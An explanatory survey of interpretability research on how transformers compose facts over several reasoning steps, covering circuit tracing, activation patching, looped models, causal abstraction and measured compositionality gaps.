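In the induction head, one earlier result feeds one later head. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces a longer chain in a transformer with two encoder layers, which read the prompt, and two decoder layers, which write the answer. The task resembles the colour languages that Lake and Baroni used. A prompt might contain the question *B S A*, the meanings *A* = red, *B* = blue and *D* = pink, and one solved example, *A S D* = pink red. The example shows that *S* swaps its neighbours, so the answer is *red blue*. The model answered 98 per cent of 2,000 new prompts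 correctly.

The circuit works with places in a phrase:

1. One head gives each symbol in the prompt its place in the question. *B* is first and *A* is third.
2. Another head passes these places on to the colours, so blue now carries "first" and red carries "third".
3. In the solved example, two further heads link each colour on the right to its symbol on the left. Pink came from the third place and red from the first.
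4. As the decoder starts its answer, a head attends to the first colour on the right of the solved example, pink, and picks up "third".
5. The output head uses "third" as its query, finds the colour whose key carries "third", and writes *red*.

For the next word, the decoder moves to the second colour in the solved example, retrieves "first", and outputs *blue*. One pathway computes each colour's position in the question and supplies the output head's key. Another computes which position the rule calls for next and supplies the query. Neither pathway needs to represent the colours that the other processes.

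Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace the chain backwards. They froze the output head's queries, replaced the direct input from all but one encoder head with its average, and measured how well the output head still picked the right token. This worked for the keys, but for the queries they had to remove one head at a time instead, because two heads each supply half of the information. A symbol's place in the rule depends on where it stands relative to *S*, and one head carries the symbol's position while the other carries the position of *S*.

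In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped the positions of *A* and *B* in the values of the head in step 1 and left everything else unchanged. If the account is right, the output head should then attend to blue instead of red, and it did. Damage to the network could have weakened or scattered the head's attention, but was unlikely to have redirected it to the one colour the account predicts. Tang and colleagues did not show a complete change in the words the model wrote, because they altered only one route and other heads do similar jobs. The algorithm they describe also applies a single function to a phrase, so it doesn't explain how a model would feed one function's result into another.

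### Two-step questions in language models

Large language models have to combine facts they learned separately, and they often fail. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this with 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). Besides antonyms in Spanish, German and French, they include going from a book to its author's year of birth, from a landmark to the capital of its country, and from x to 2(x + 100). The compositionality gap is

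(cases with every step right but the combination wrong) / (cases with every step right)

Llama 3 with three billion weights had a gap of between 20 and 100 per cent, depending on the task. How often it knew the steps of a task did not predict how often it could combine them; the correlation across tasks was zero. For a wider set of models, Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled four tasks with 100 examples each:

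| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion weights. Some of the gap may have little to do with combining facts. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" to the solved examples in the prompt, the gap fell more steeply with size, and the 70-billion-weight model came much closer to closing it.

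They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer inside the three-billion-parameter model. For each case, they took the best rank the intermediate word reached at any layer and scored it as 1 divided by that rank, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1. The cases mostly split into two groups, with 82 per cent scoring either at least 0.5 or below 0.1. In nearly every individual case, the intermediate word was visible in the antonym task and not visible in the film task. Tasks with the same structure could leave different traces, as 2(x + 10) and 2(x + 100) did. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer was visible (r² = 0.22).

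The geometry of the model's vocabulary did predict how visible the intermediate answer was. Each word has one vector as an input and another as an output. For some tasks, adding the same fixed shift to every input word's vector gives a result close to the output vector of the right answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted such a shift on 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The intermediate answer was less visible in tasks where the shift worked better, with an r² of 0.65. Four other models gave similar results.

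They interpret this to mean that a model treats a well-represented relation as a single step and composes two steps only where it lacks such a relation. This is plausible, but the correlation is based on 12 tasks, because the model solved too few cases of the other six. r² fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the activations. Nobody altered the geometry to see whether the mechanism would change.

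### When a visible answer is also a used one

A model may not use an antonym that can be detected inside it. After reading the word *bogus*, it may bring up related words, including *authentic*, whatever the question is, and produce *auténtico* by a separate route. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found intermediate answers in many cases where the model's final answer was wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which a model retrieved the bridge entity, such as the author in a question about a book, but its higher layers often failed to use it.

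To test whether a model uses an intermediate answer, one can replace it with a different one and check whether the final answer changes as predicted. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this by copying a state from a German run into a Spanish one. The words below illustrate the four outcomes when the German run asks for the opposite of *hot* and the Spanish run asks for the opposite of *bogus*. The numbers use the paper's own measure, averaged over many such pairs.

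| Possible answer | What it would show | Change |
|---|---|---|
| auténtico | the original answer survives | −0.95 |
| frío | the model translates the copied antonym, *cold*, into Spanish | +0.20 |
| kalt | the state also carries the German answer or the instruction to use German | +0.24 |
| authentisch | only the instruction to use German carries over | −0.40 |

The large fall for *auténtico* is weak evidence, because copying in a state from another run can easily disrupt what the model was doing. The rise for *frío* is stronger evidence, because *frío* was not the answer to either prompt. The model must have combined *cold* from one run with the instruction to use Spanish from the other. This supports a real call between modules, even though the copied state contained more than the antonym.

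The same kind of experiment gave a different result for arithmetic. Copying a state from a run on 2(x + 10) into a run on 2(x + 100) mostly moved the model towards the first run's final answer. The state may therefore have already contained that answer, leaving nothing for a later step to compute.

A cleaner test would copy only the few dimensions that carry the intermediate answer, at a layer before the final answer has formed. It would then compare the effect with that of an equally large change in unrelated dimensions. Even this would be a weaker test than swapping the module itself.

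Anthropic ran a more selective experiment of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute built from more interpretable features. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce *Austin*. A weaker path also ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in features for California, the model answered *Sacramento*.

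The same study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some addition features in very different settings. One group responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It is active in plain sums, but also in text with no plus sign, such as when the model has to work out a journal issue's year from its volume number. The group looks like a small routine that many different computations use.

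Attribution graphs describe the substitute model, and a substitute that spans several layers can compress a chain of steps into one. This matters little for the Dallas graph, which kept its middle step, or for the California experiment, which took place in the real model. It matters more for graphs that show only a direct path.

### Does each step have its own layers?

If a model answers a two-step question by calling one module and then another, the bridge entity should appear in lower layers than the final answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this for longer questions. They used questions with two, three and four steps, or hops, and analysed cases where a model answered the whole question and every separate step correctly.

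To read a vector, they copied it into a different prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by a blank, and let the model describe whatever the vector represents. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the question's subject, and for the final answer at the last token of the whole question. For Llama 3 with eight billion weights, the average layers at which these first became readable were:

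| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer | Questions in which the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% |

A layer can read only what lower layers have written. If the bridge entity really first appears at layer 5 or 6, an answer at layer 4 cannot depend on it. So either the model computed the answer without the bridge entity, or the bridge entity was already present earlier in a form the method could not detect.

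The averages are less clear-cut than the percentages. In GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, the first bridge entity in four-hop questions appeared at layer 5.37 on average and the final answer at 9.47, which is the conventional order. Vectors from very low layers can also produce random descriptions, which may mention a common country or city by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the 90 per cent of descriptions least similar to the question. The difference for four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17.

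Their own explanation is that lower layers recall many candidate facts at once, some of them prompted by the last words of the question, and that attention in higher layers picks out the answer. An early candidate can then bias the choice, an effect they compare to intuition. To test for this bias, they ran the model with noise added to the subject and copied activations from that run into a normal one, one place at a time. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in low layers reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama 3, disturbing those tokens had much less effect than disturbing the subject.

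So the early signals matter less in the model where the answer most clearly appears early. The study is good evidence against the idea that every hop has its own band of layers. It is much weaker evidence against calls between modules, because a model can represent a likely answer early and still reach the answer through the bridge entity, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a shortcut and a two-step route to Austin.

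### Frontier models without written reasoning

Shortcuts also make it hard to judge from scores how well models combine facts in a single pass. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) includes a test question that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the actress and the country often occur together in its training data. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

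Another remedy is to use invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. A model may thus recall a fact easily when asked for it directly, yet be unable to use it as a second step.

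This ability seems to develop late in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those other people. The task resembles the lookup that the tiny network in *Assign and Add* mastered, but these models had only general training. Even with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, none reliably beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question.

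Frontier models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions whose steps have nothing to do with each other, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the likeliest answer would score below 5 per cent. The models had to answer at once, though most did better if the prompt ended with filler, here the numbers from 1 to 300:

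| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so answers that included any had to be discarded. Greenblatt estimated that the chance of hidden reasoning having greatly inflated Gemini's scores was a little under 10 per cent.

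Some follow-up tests suggest that the difficulty lies in recalling a stored fact from a result that has only just formed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when it had to recall two numbers and add them, which it can do by looking up both at the same time. When it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 36 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem several times and included tables of every fact it might need, so it can follow a chain of lookups.

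Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. That time has been doubling about half as fast as the comparable measure for agents that reason in writing. The paper attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

The newest models nevertheless far exceed Greenblatt's results. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five hops without written reasoning, even when some of them need fairly obscure facts, while GPT-5.6 Sol can handle two or three. The post suggests that looping, in which a model runs the same layers several times, is probably especially useful here because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers.

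## Calling a lower module again later in the computation

A program can call the same function twice and use the result of the first call as the input to the second. A transformer has trouble doing this in a single pass, because each layer uses only the outputs of lower layers. Take the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". Suppose a model recalls facts about people in layer 3, but *John Lennon* doesn't appear in its activations until layer 6. Layer 3 has already run, so it can't look up Lennon's spouse. Later positions don't help either, because attention can use the output of layer 6 only in layer 7 or above.

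The network could store a second copy of the facts in higher layers, or run the same layers again on their own output. It could also output *John Lennon* as text and then process that text as new input.

### Answers that arrive too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in ordinary language models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from the public database Wikidata. For each model, they removed questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, for example if it completed "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with *Yoko Ono*.

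They read the model's vectors with the same descriptive prompt that Liu and colleagues later used for longer questions. LLaMA 2 13B has 40 layers. On questions it answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9. The method found the bridge entity in only 49 per cent of these questions and the answer in 71 per cent, so the averages leave out many cases.

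Biran and colleagues then tested questions that a model answered incorrectly although it had learned both facts. They took a vector from a higher layer, inserted it at the same position in a lower layer, and resumed the computation from there. This method, which they call back-patching, produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

This suggests that many failures come from running out of suitable layers. But the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, so luck may account for some of the successes. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation of every kind, so it can't show whether the upper layers lacked a particular fact or just needed more computation.

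### A second copy of the facts

For *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues controlled everything the model learned by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, and on two-step questions built from 95 per cent of those facts. The model mastered its training data in about 14,000 training steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions built from the same 95 per cent correctly. It needed roughly 50 times as much training to get nearly all of them right, a delay in generalising that researchers call grokking. The model had learned the other 5 per cent of facts individually but never seen them used in two-step questions, and its accuracy on questions built from them was still zero after two million steps.

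Wang and colleagues used patching and the logit lens, and found that the lower five layers recalled the first fact and the upper three recalled the second. The network therefore needed two copies of any fact it might use in either step. Storing two copies still takes less storage than memorising every answer. In one set-up with 273,600 two-step training questions, a network that memorised the answers would have to store 313,600 items, including the 40,000 facts, while two copies of every fact come to 80,000. They argue that training eventually favours the solution that stores less, partly because training penalises large weights.

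But training doesn't push the network to copy a fact into its upper layers if no training question uses that fact as a second step. This would explain the score of zero.

Results on a comparison task support the explanation. The model had to decide, for instance, which of two people was younger, and it succeeded even with facts it had learned only in isolation. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the lower layers can do both at once and one copy of the facts is enough.

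### Which fact has to be practised

In the questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed, it had learned both facts only on their own, so either step could have been at fault. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two. Its researchers trained an eight-layer model on similar data, with 38,000 facts that could appear in two-step training questions and 2,000 that never did. I and O stand for these two kinds of fact. For example:

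- Ana's teacher is Ben (I).
- Dan's brother is Ben (O).
- Ben's birthplace is Oslo (I).
- Ben's doctor is Eva (O).

These facts give one question for each of the paper's four tests. The model has learned every fact, but none of the test questions appears in training. The last column is for a version of the model whose upper four layers have the same weights as its lower four.

| Test | Question | Answer | Ordinary model | Shared layers |
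|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Where was Ana's teacher born? | Oslo | 100% | 100% |
| OI | Where was Dan's brother born? | Oslo | over 80% | 97% |
| IO | Who is Ana's teacher's doctor? | Eva | near 0% | 97% |
| OO | Who is Dan's brother's doctor? | Eva | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary model could find Ben through either kind of fact. Once it had found Ben, it could look up the birthplace but not the doctor.

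The model can succeed on OI only if its upper layers can use *Ben* whichever fact produced it. To test this, the researchers located the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5 and replaced it with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. In the example, the model would answer where Ana's teacher was born using the vector for *Ben* from "Dan's brother". Early in training, these replacements usually made the answer wrong. Replacements from I facts began to work as the II score rose, and those from O facts began to work later, as the OI score rose. Adding random noise to the vector reduced accuracy, which confirms that the upper layers use it.

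The model therefore gradually developed a common format for *Ben*, which is part of what a black-box interface requires. But both vectors came from the same lower layers, so the experiment doesn't test whether the upper layers could use *Ben* from a module that works differently.

The failure with Eva comes from how the model learns single facts. Given "Ben's doctor", the lower layers find *Eva* by layer 5. The upper layers only need to turn that answer into an output, so they never learn to get from *Ben* to *Eva*.

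Two results support this account. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the final layer's vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, but it did much worse for two-step questions. In layers 6 to 8, blocking attention to the entity's position hardly changed accuracy on single facts, while blocking attention to the position holding the bridge entity reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

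They then fed layer 6 internal vectors for an entity and a relation, such as *Ben* and *doctor*, and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce *Eva*. This training used individual O facts and no two-step questions about them, but it substantially improved the IO and OO scores. That is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked their own copy of the lookup.

### Does ordinary text supply the second copy?

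Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, repeated the test with sentences instead of symbols. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer. Everyone appeared in short biographies, but only some people also appeared in two-step texts, such as one stating when someone's friend was born.

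GPT-2-style models pretrained without two-step texts recalled at least 93 per cent of single facts but almost never combined two. The researchers tried nine ways of augmenting the pretraining text. The best raised accuracy on two-step questions to 76 per cent for people who had appeared in two-step texts, even if fine-tuning had not included them. For people who had never appeared in such texts, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every format. A Llama-style model showed the same pattern.

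Texts that named the bridge person did not help by themselves. Accuracy was 2 per cent even for people who appeared in them. Texts that left the bridge person out raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 per cent. Seeing the intermediate step written out evidently did not teach the models to do it without writing it out. None of the formats helped with three-step questions.

These results fit the second-copy explanation, but they cover fewer cases than the four-way split. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so every question about the unexposed people combined two unpractised facts, as in the OO test. The largest model also had only 774 million weights.

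A missing copy of a fact can't fully explain the errors on the birth-year questions in *Physics of Language Models*, because the prompt supplies all the facts. The models that barely beat guessing on these questions scored at least 99.1 per cent when the prompt gave the required year directly, so the extra step was the problem. To take that step in one pass, a model must find a name and then use it in another search. It presumably needs a second copy of the search procedure, rather than of the facts, in its higher layers.

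Neither other wordings nor combining attention with other kinds of layer made the models reliable. The paper recommends including two-step examples early in pretraining, because the skill would probably be hard to add later. Finding out which designs learn the skill best is also expensive, since each of the largest runs costs about $100,000.

Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra are well beyond this level, but outsiders can't tell whether they store several copies of their facts, since their designs and training data are secret.

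### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer doesn't need the second copy. If its first pass through the layers finds *Ben*, the next pass can use the same weights to look up Ben's doctor. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the lower and upper halves of their model the same weights. The model eventually learned to answer questions built from unpractised facts, but much later than it learned to answer the others.

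*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses the same arrangement for the results in the last column of the table above. On natural-language questions from Wikidata, its GPT-style looped model scored 79 per cent on IO and 66 per cent on OO. For the symbolic task, an appendix gives scores of 80 per cent on OI and 60 per cent on OO, which are lower than those in the table. The table's higher scores may come from a deeper version of the model, since the paper found that extra layers helped.

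Sharing weights also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. The researchers compared the entity's vector after layer 5 in a two-step question with its vector after layer 1 in a single-fact question. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Layer 5 of the looped model is layer 1 run again, so it works best if an intermediate result looks like an ordinary input.

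In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether looping helps only by adding computation. They compared a model that runs four layers twice with one that has eight separate layers, which uses the same amount of computation. The eight-layer model found the bridge entity for unpractised facts but never completed the second step. The looped model first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer new questions built from practised facts, and finally learned to complete the second step for unpractised facts.

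Their looped models could also handle longer chains than those in training when run for more loops. Varying the number of loops during training helped most. But too many loops made the answers worse, a problem Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Unlike a function in a program, which stops once it returns its result, a looped model can keep changing an answer that is already correct.

### The right answer in the wrong format

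Looping makes the stored facts available again, but the second pass must also be able to read what the first pass produced. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clear case where it could not. They trained a looped transformer on facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but on two-step questions about only one of them. It correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about that group and 8.3 per cent of those about the other.

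After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 in both groups. But the vector at that point was not much like the embedding that normally represents the entity's token at the input. Their cosine similarity was 0.33 for the practised group and 0.27 for the other. The second loop therefore received the right entity in an unfamiliar form.

Fu and colleagues repaired the format without retraining the network. Between the loops, they replaced the bridge entity's vector h with

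(1 − α)h + αe

where e is the embedding of the token that the logit lens ranked highest, scaled to a standard size. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the unpractised group rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent. At about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100 per cent for both groups. The weights already contained everything needed for the second step, so this is strong evidence that the format was at fault. It also shows that a later module may be unable to use a result that the logit lens can read perfectly.

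The looped models that did better had trained on more two-step questions. Fu and colleagues used two such questions for each practised fact, Kohli and colleagues about seven, and Wang and colleagues 12.6. A looped network may learn a common format by itself if it gets enough practice.

Fu and colleagues propose a design called DiscoLoop that builds in the correction. After each loop, it converts the prediction at every position into an embedding and adds this to the position's vector. In their experiments, DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training.

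### Calls that a network learns and then loses

The symbol experiments described above all trained models to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that this difference can stop one module from calling another. They rewrote Fu and colleagues' task in a miniature language, with sentences of the form "a's mother's birthplace is c". An ordinary looped model, an eight-layer model and DiscoLoop all had at most 1.2 per cent accuracy on the unpractised group.

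Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton. Between the loops, a Baton model converts its prediction for the bridge entity into an embedding and stores it in a separate slot, which the second loop can read. They propose three conditions for success:

1. Both steps use the same computation that answers single facts.
2. The bridge entity reaches the second step as its ordinary token embedding.
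3. The position that gives the answer can't read an embedding of the answer it reached in the first loop. Otherwise it could simply copy that answer on single facts, and the second loop would stop practising the lookup.

DiscoLoop violates the third condition. When Zhang and Chen removed its feedback at the answer position, it scored 97 and 100 per cent in two runs on Fu and colleagues' original format.

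They also predicted what would happen if a Baton model broke the second condition, and tested this by storing the hidden vector, scaled to the same size, instead of the embedding. Accuracy on the unpractised group fell from 99 to 2 per cent, although the first loop still identified at least 99.9 per cent of the bridge entities correctly. Accuracy on the practised group remained at 92 per cent, so a network can learn to use an unfamiliar format for the entities it practises with.

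Two of the three Baton variants were almost perfect when trained only on answers, but one of them failed completely when trained on every token. In that variant, the position that should find the bridge entity also has to predict the next word, which names a relation. The other variant finds the bridge entity in a separate stream with no prediction target. With the same training on every token, its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78 per cent but fell to 49 per cent by the end.

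During this decline, the model still answered all single-fact questions about the unpractised group correctly and usually found the right bridge entity. Putting the correct embedding in the slot raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the damage was to the model's ability to use the bridge entity in the second step.

Part of the problem comes from words that the context doesn't determine. After "a's mother's", for example, the next word could name any of her relations. Zhang and Chen replaced the targets for such words with equal probabilities for all the possible next words, but accuracy still declined. With these targets, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent only when they also stopped training the model on the words before the answer in two-step sentences. They don't know how predicting those words damages the second step, or whether this also happens in large language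 models.

### How many layers a longer chain needs

If every call takes c layers and needs the previous call's result, a chain of k calls needs c × k layers. A network can sometimes use far fewer layers by combining the functions before their input is available. It can combine eight functions into four pairs, then two groups of four, and then a single function, which takes three rounds instead of eight sequential calls.

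*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that a transformer with

log₂ k + 1

layers can do this if k is a power of two. In its task, each function rearranges N items, and the chain alternates between k functions built into the weights and k given in the prompt. The construction uses vectors with kN(3 + log₂ k) numbers. For k = 8 and N = 10, it needs four layers and 480 numbers per vector. For k = 64 and N = 1,000, it needs only seven layers but 576,000 numbers per vector.

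The width can stay constant in a simpler task, where the model repeats an induction head's search k times. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a solution with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down) and one attention head per layer, so eight searches take five layers.

The same paper argues that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. The argument relies on an unproved conjecture and assumes that k grows as a fixed power of the prompt's length, with an exponent of at most 1/2, and that the width multiplied by the number of heads grows more slowly than k.

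A single layer is not enough even for two functions if their tables are large. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers functions on n possible inputs and a layer with H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits of precision per number. The layer can't compose every such pair correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log n.

With 32 heads, 4,096 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is about 2.1 million. For tables of 150,000 entries, the right side is about 2.6 million with a base-2 logarithm, so such a layer would fail on some pairs.

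The constructions with few layers compute combined functions for many possible inputs at once and then select the one they need, rather than calling a function on an intermediate result. For stored facts, the network would need a combined relation such as "teacher's doctor" ready for every person. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### Why writing a step down works

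When a model writes *John Lennon* in answer to the first part of a question, those words become part of its input. Layer 1 receives their ordinary embeddings, and every layer can then process them, so the model can recall Lennon's spouse with the same weights it uses when a person asks about Lennon directly. It doesn't need a second copy of the fact or a special format for the intermediate result.

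Baton's slots provide the same advantage inside the network. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a study by Yao and colleagues in which training on written intermediate steps brought accuracy on the OO test to nearly 100 per cent. The near-perfect scores of Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models are consistent with this. However, someone must supply the intermediate steps for training, which a looped model doesn't require.

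A written word is also a narrow interface. A GPT-2 token conveys less than 16 bits, far less than the model's internal vectors can hold, so most by-products of the first step can't pass through the word itself.

Later steps can still use activations from earlier positions, because attention gives the upper layers access to them. Writing a step down lets the model call a lower module again using only the written text, but the model doesn't have to rely on that text. This would explain how some of Pruthi and colleagues' models recovered from wrong intermediate strings.

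A model can also combine written and silent steps. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two steps silently for each one it writes could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

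## Testing the black-box claim by swapping the lower module

The most direct test of the black-box claim is to replace the antonym module with a different one that produces the same antonyms and see whether the translation module still works.

A second antonym module is rarely available, so most experiments replace only the module's output with one from another run of the same network. The theory of causal abstraction specifies what the network should then do if the black-box claim is true.

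### Three digits, added by hand

Suppose a network receives three digits, a, b and c, and always outputs their sum. It might work like a program that first computes S = a + b and then S + c. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain their test. The investigator picks a place in the network, L, that might hold S, and then works through these steps:

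1. Run the program on (4, 5, 6) and note that S is 9.
2. Run the program on (1, 2, 3), but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save its activations at L.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite L with the saved activations. If L does the job of S, the network should output 12.

This swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a program predicts the exact result. The test is strict because the predicted answer, 12, is wrong for both inputs. The network can only produce it by combining a sum from one run with a digit from the other.

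Copying L from (3, 0, 7) should leave the output at 6, because S is 3 for both inputs. This swap comes closer to replacing the module itself, since it keeps the lower module's answer but changes how the network computed it.

Here is what four networks would do. All of them add three digits perfectly in normal use.

| What the upper part computes | (1, 2, 3), no swap | L from (4, 5, 6) | L from (3, 0, 7) |
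|---|---|---|---|
| the sum in L, plus c | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| half the sum in L, plus half of a + b, plus c | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| a + b + c, without using L | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| the sum in L, plus c, plus the difference between a copy of a kept in L and a itself | 6 | 15 | 8 |

Only the network in the first row behaves like the program. The second-row network also reads a and b directly. Its two sources always match on ordinary inputs, so no test of its answers on those inputs would reveal the problem, but after the first swap they differ and it outputs 9. The network in the last row depends on a by-product of the addition and gives wrong answers even when L holds the correct sum.

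The swap that changes the sum tests whether the upper part uses L, and the swap that keeps the sum tests whether the upper part's output depends on where the sum came from. An investigator needs both swaps to test the black-box claim, because a network that doesn't use L at all would still pass the second test.

A network can also pass both tests without adding anything below L. If L holds a and b separately and the upper part adds all three digits, the outputs are again 12 and 6. Swapping a alone would reveal this, because a network that holds only the sum at L has no separate a to swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this idea to a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, it tests whether the model still holds the three numbers separately, has added one of the three possible pairs, or has added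 them all.

### The general theory

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) turn this procedure into a general theory. The theory requires a program and an alignment between the program and the network. The alignment gives each variable in the program its own group of neurons and a function that converts the group's activations into a value of the variable. The alignment leaves out any remaining neurons.

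The program is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place. One can change the network's activations, let the run finish and translate the final state into the program's terms. Or one can translate the change first and make it in the program. In symbols,

τ(state of the network after change i) = state of the program after change ω(i)

where τ translates states and ω translates changes.

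Many activation vectors can translate into the same value, so the equation holds only if all the vectors that stand for *authentic* have the same effect on the rest of the program's variables. This is the looser version of the black-box condition, in which a replacement module may use any numerical code that stands for the right word.

Real networks rarely fit perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

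IIA = (swaps after which the network and the program give the same output) / (swaps tried)

On the two swaps in the table, the four networks score 100, 50, 50 and 0 per cent. The score depends on which swaps the experimenter chooses. If nine swaps in ten kept the sum the same, the network that never uses L would score at least 90 per cent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a program with an IIA of 100 per cent as an exact abstraction of the network, but this is true only if the swaps cover every case.

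In a small enough system, researchers can test every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that looks at two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three shapes give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 ways to choose one input to run and another to copy from. They checked all the swaps by computer, including those that copy each of the two comparisons from a different input, and the network always agreed with the program.

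A trained network seldom keeps a variable in its own set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes briefly, therefore learns which directions to swap. If R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

This changes the activations only along the chosen directions. Training adjusts R until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts. The experimenter then tests R on input pairs not used in training.

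Geiger and colleagues (2021) also tested two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent of the hardest test right, and a recurrent network got 46 per cent. Using swaps, they found that BERT partly followed the tree-shaped logic used to label the examples, but they found no such structure in the recurrent network.

In language models, we can also swap one vector for another that represents the same value, as when we earlier replaced the vector for *Ben* with one from a different fact. The same lower layers produced both vectors, so a stricter test requires a different lower module.

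### Another network's lower layers

One source of different lower layers is another network. In model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, the experimenter runs the lower layers of network B, passes the result through a small adapter s, and feeds that to the upper layers of network A:

output = A_upper(s(B_lower(x)))

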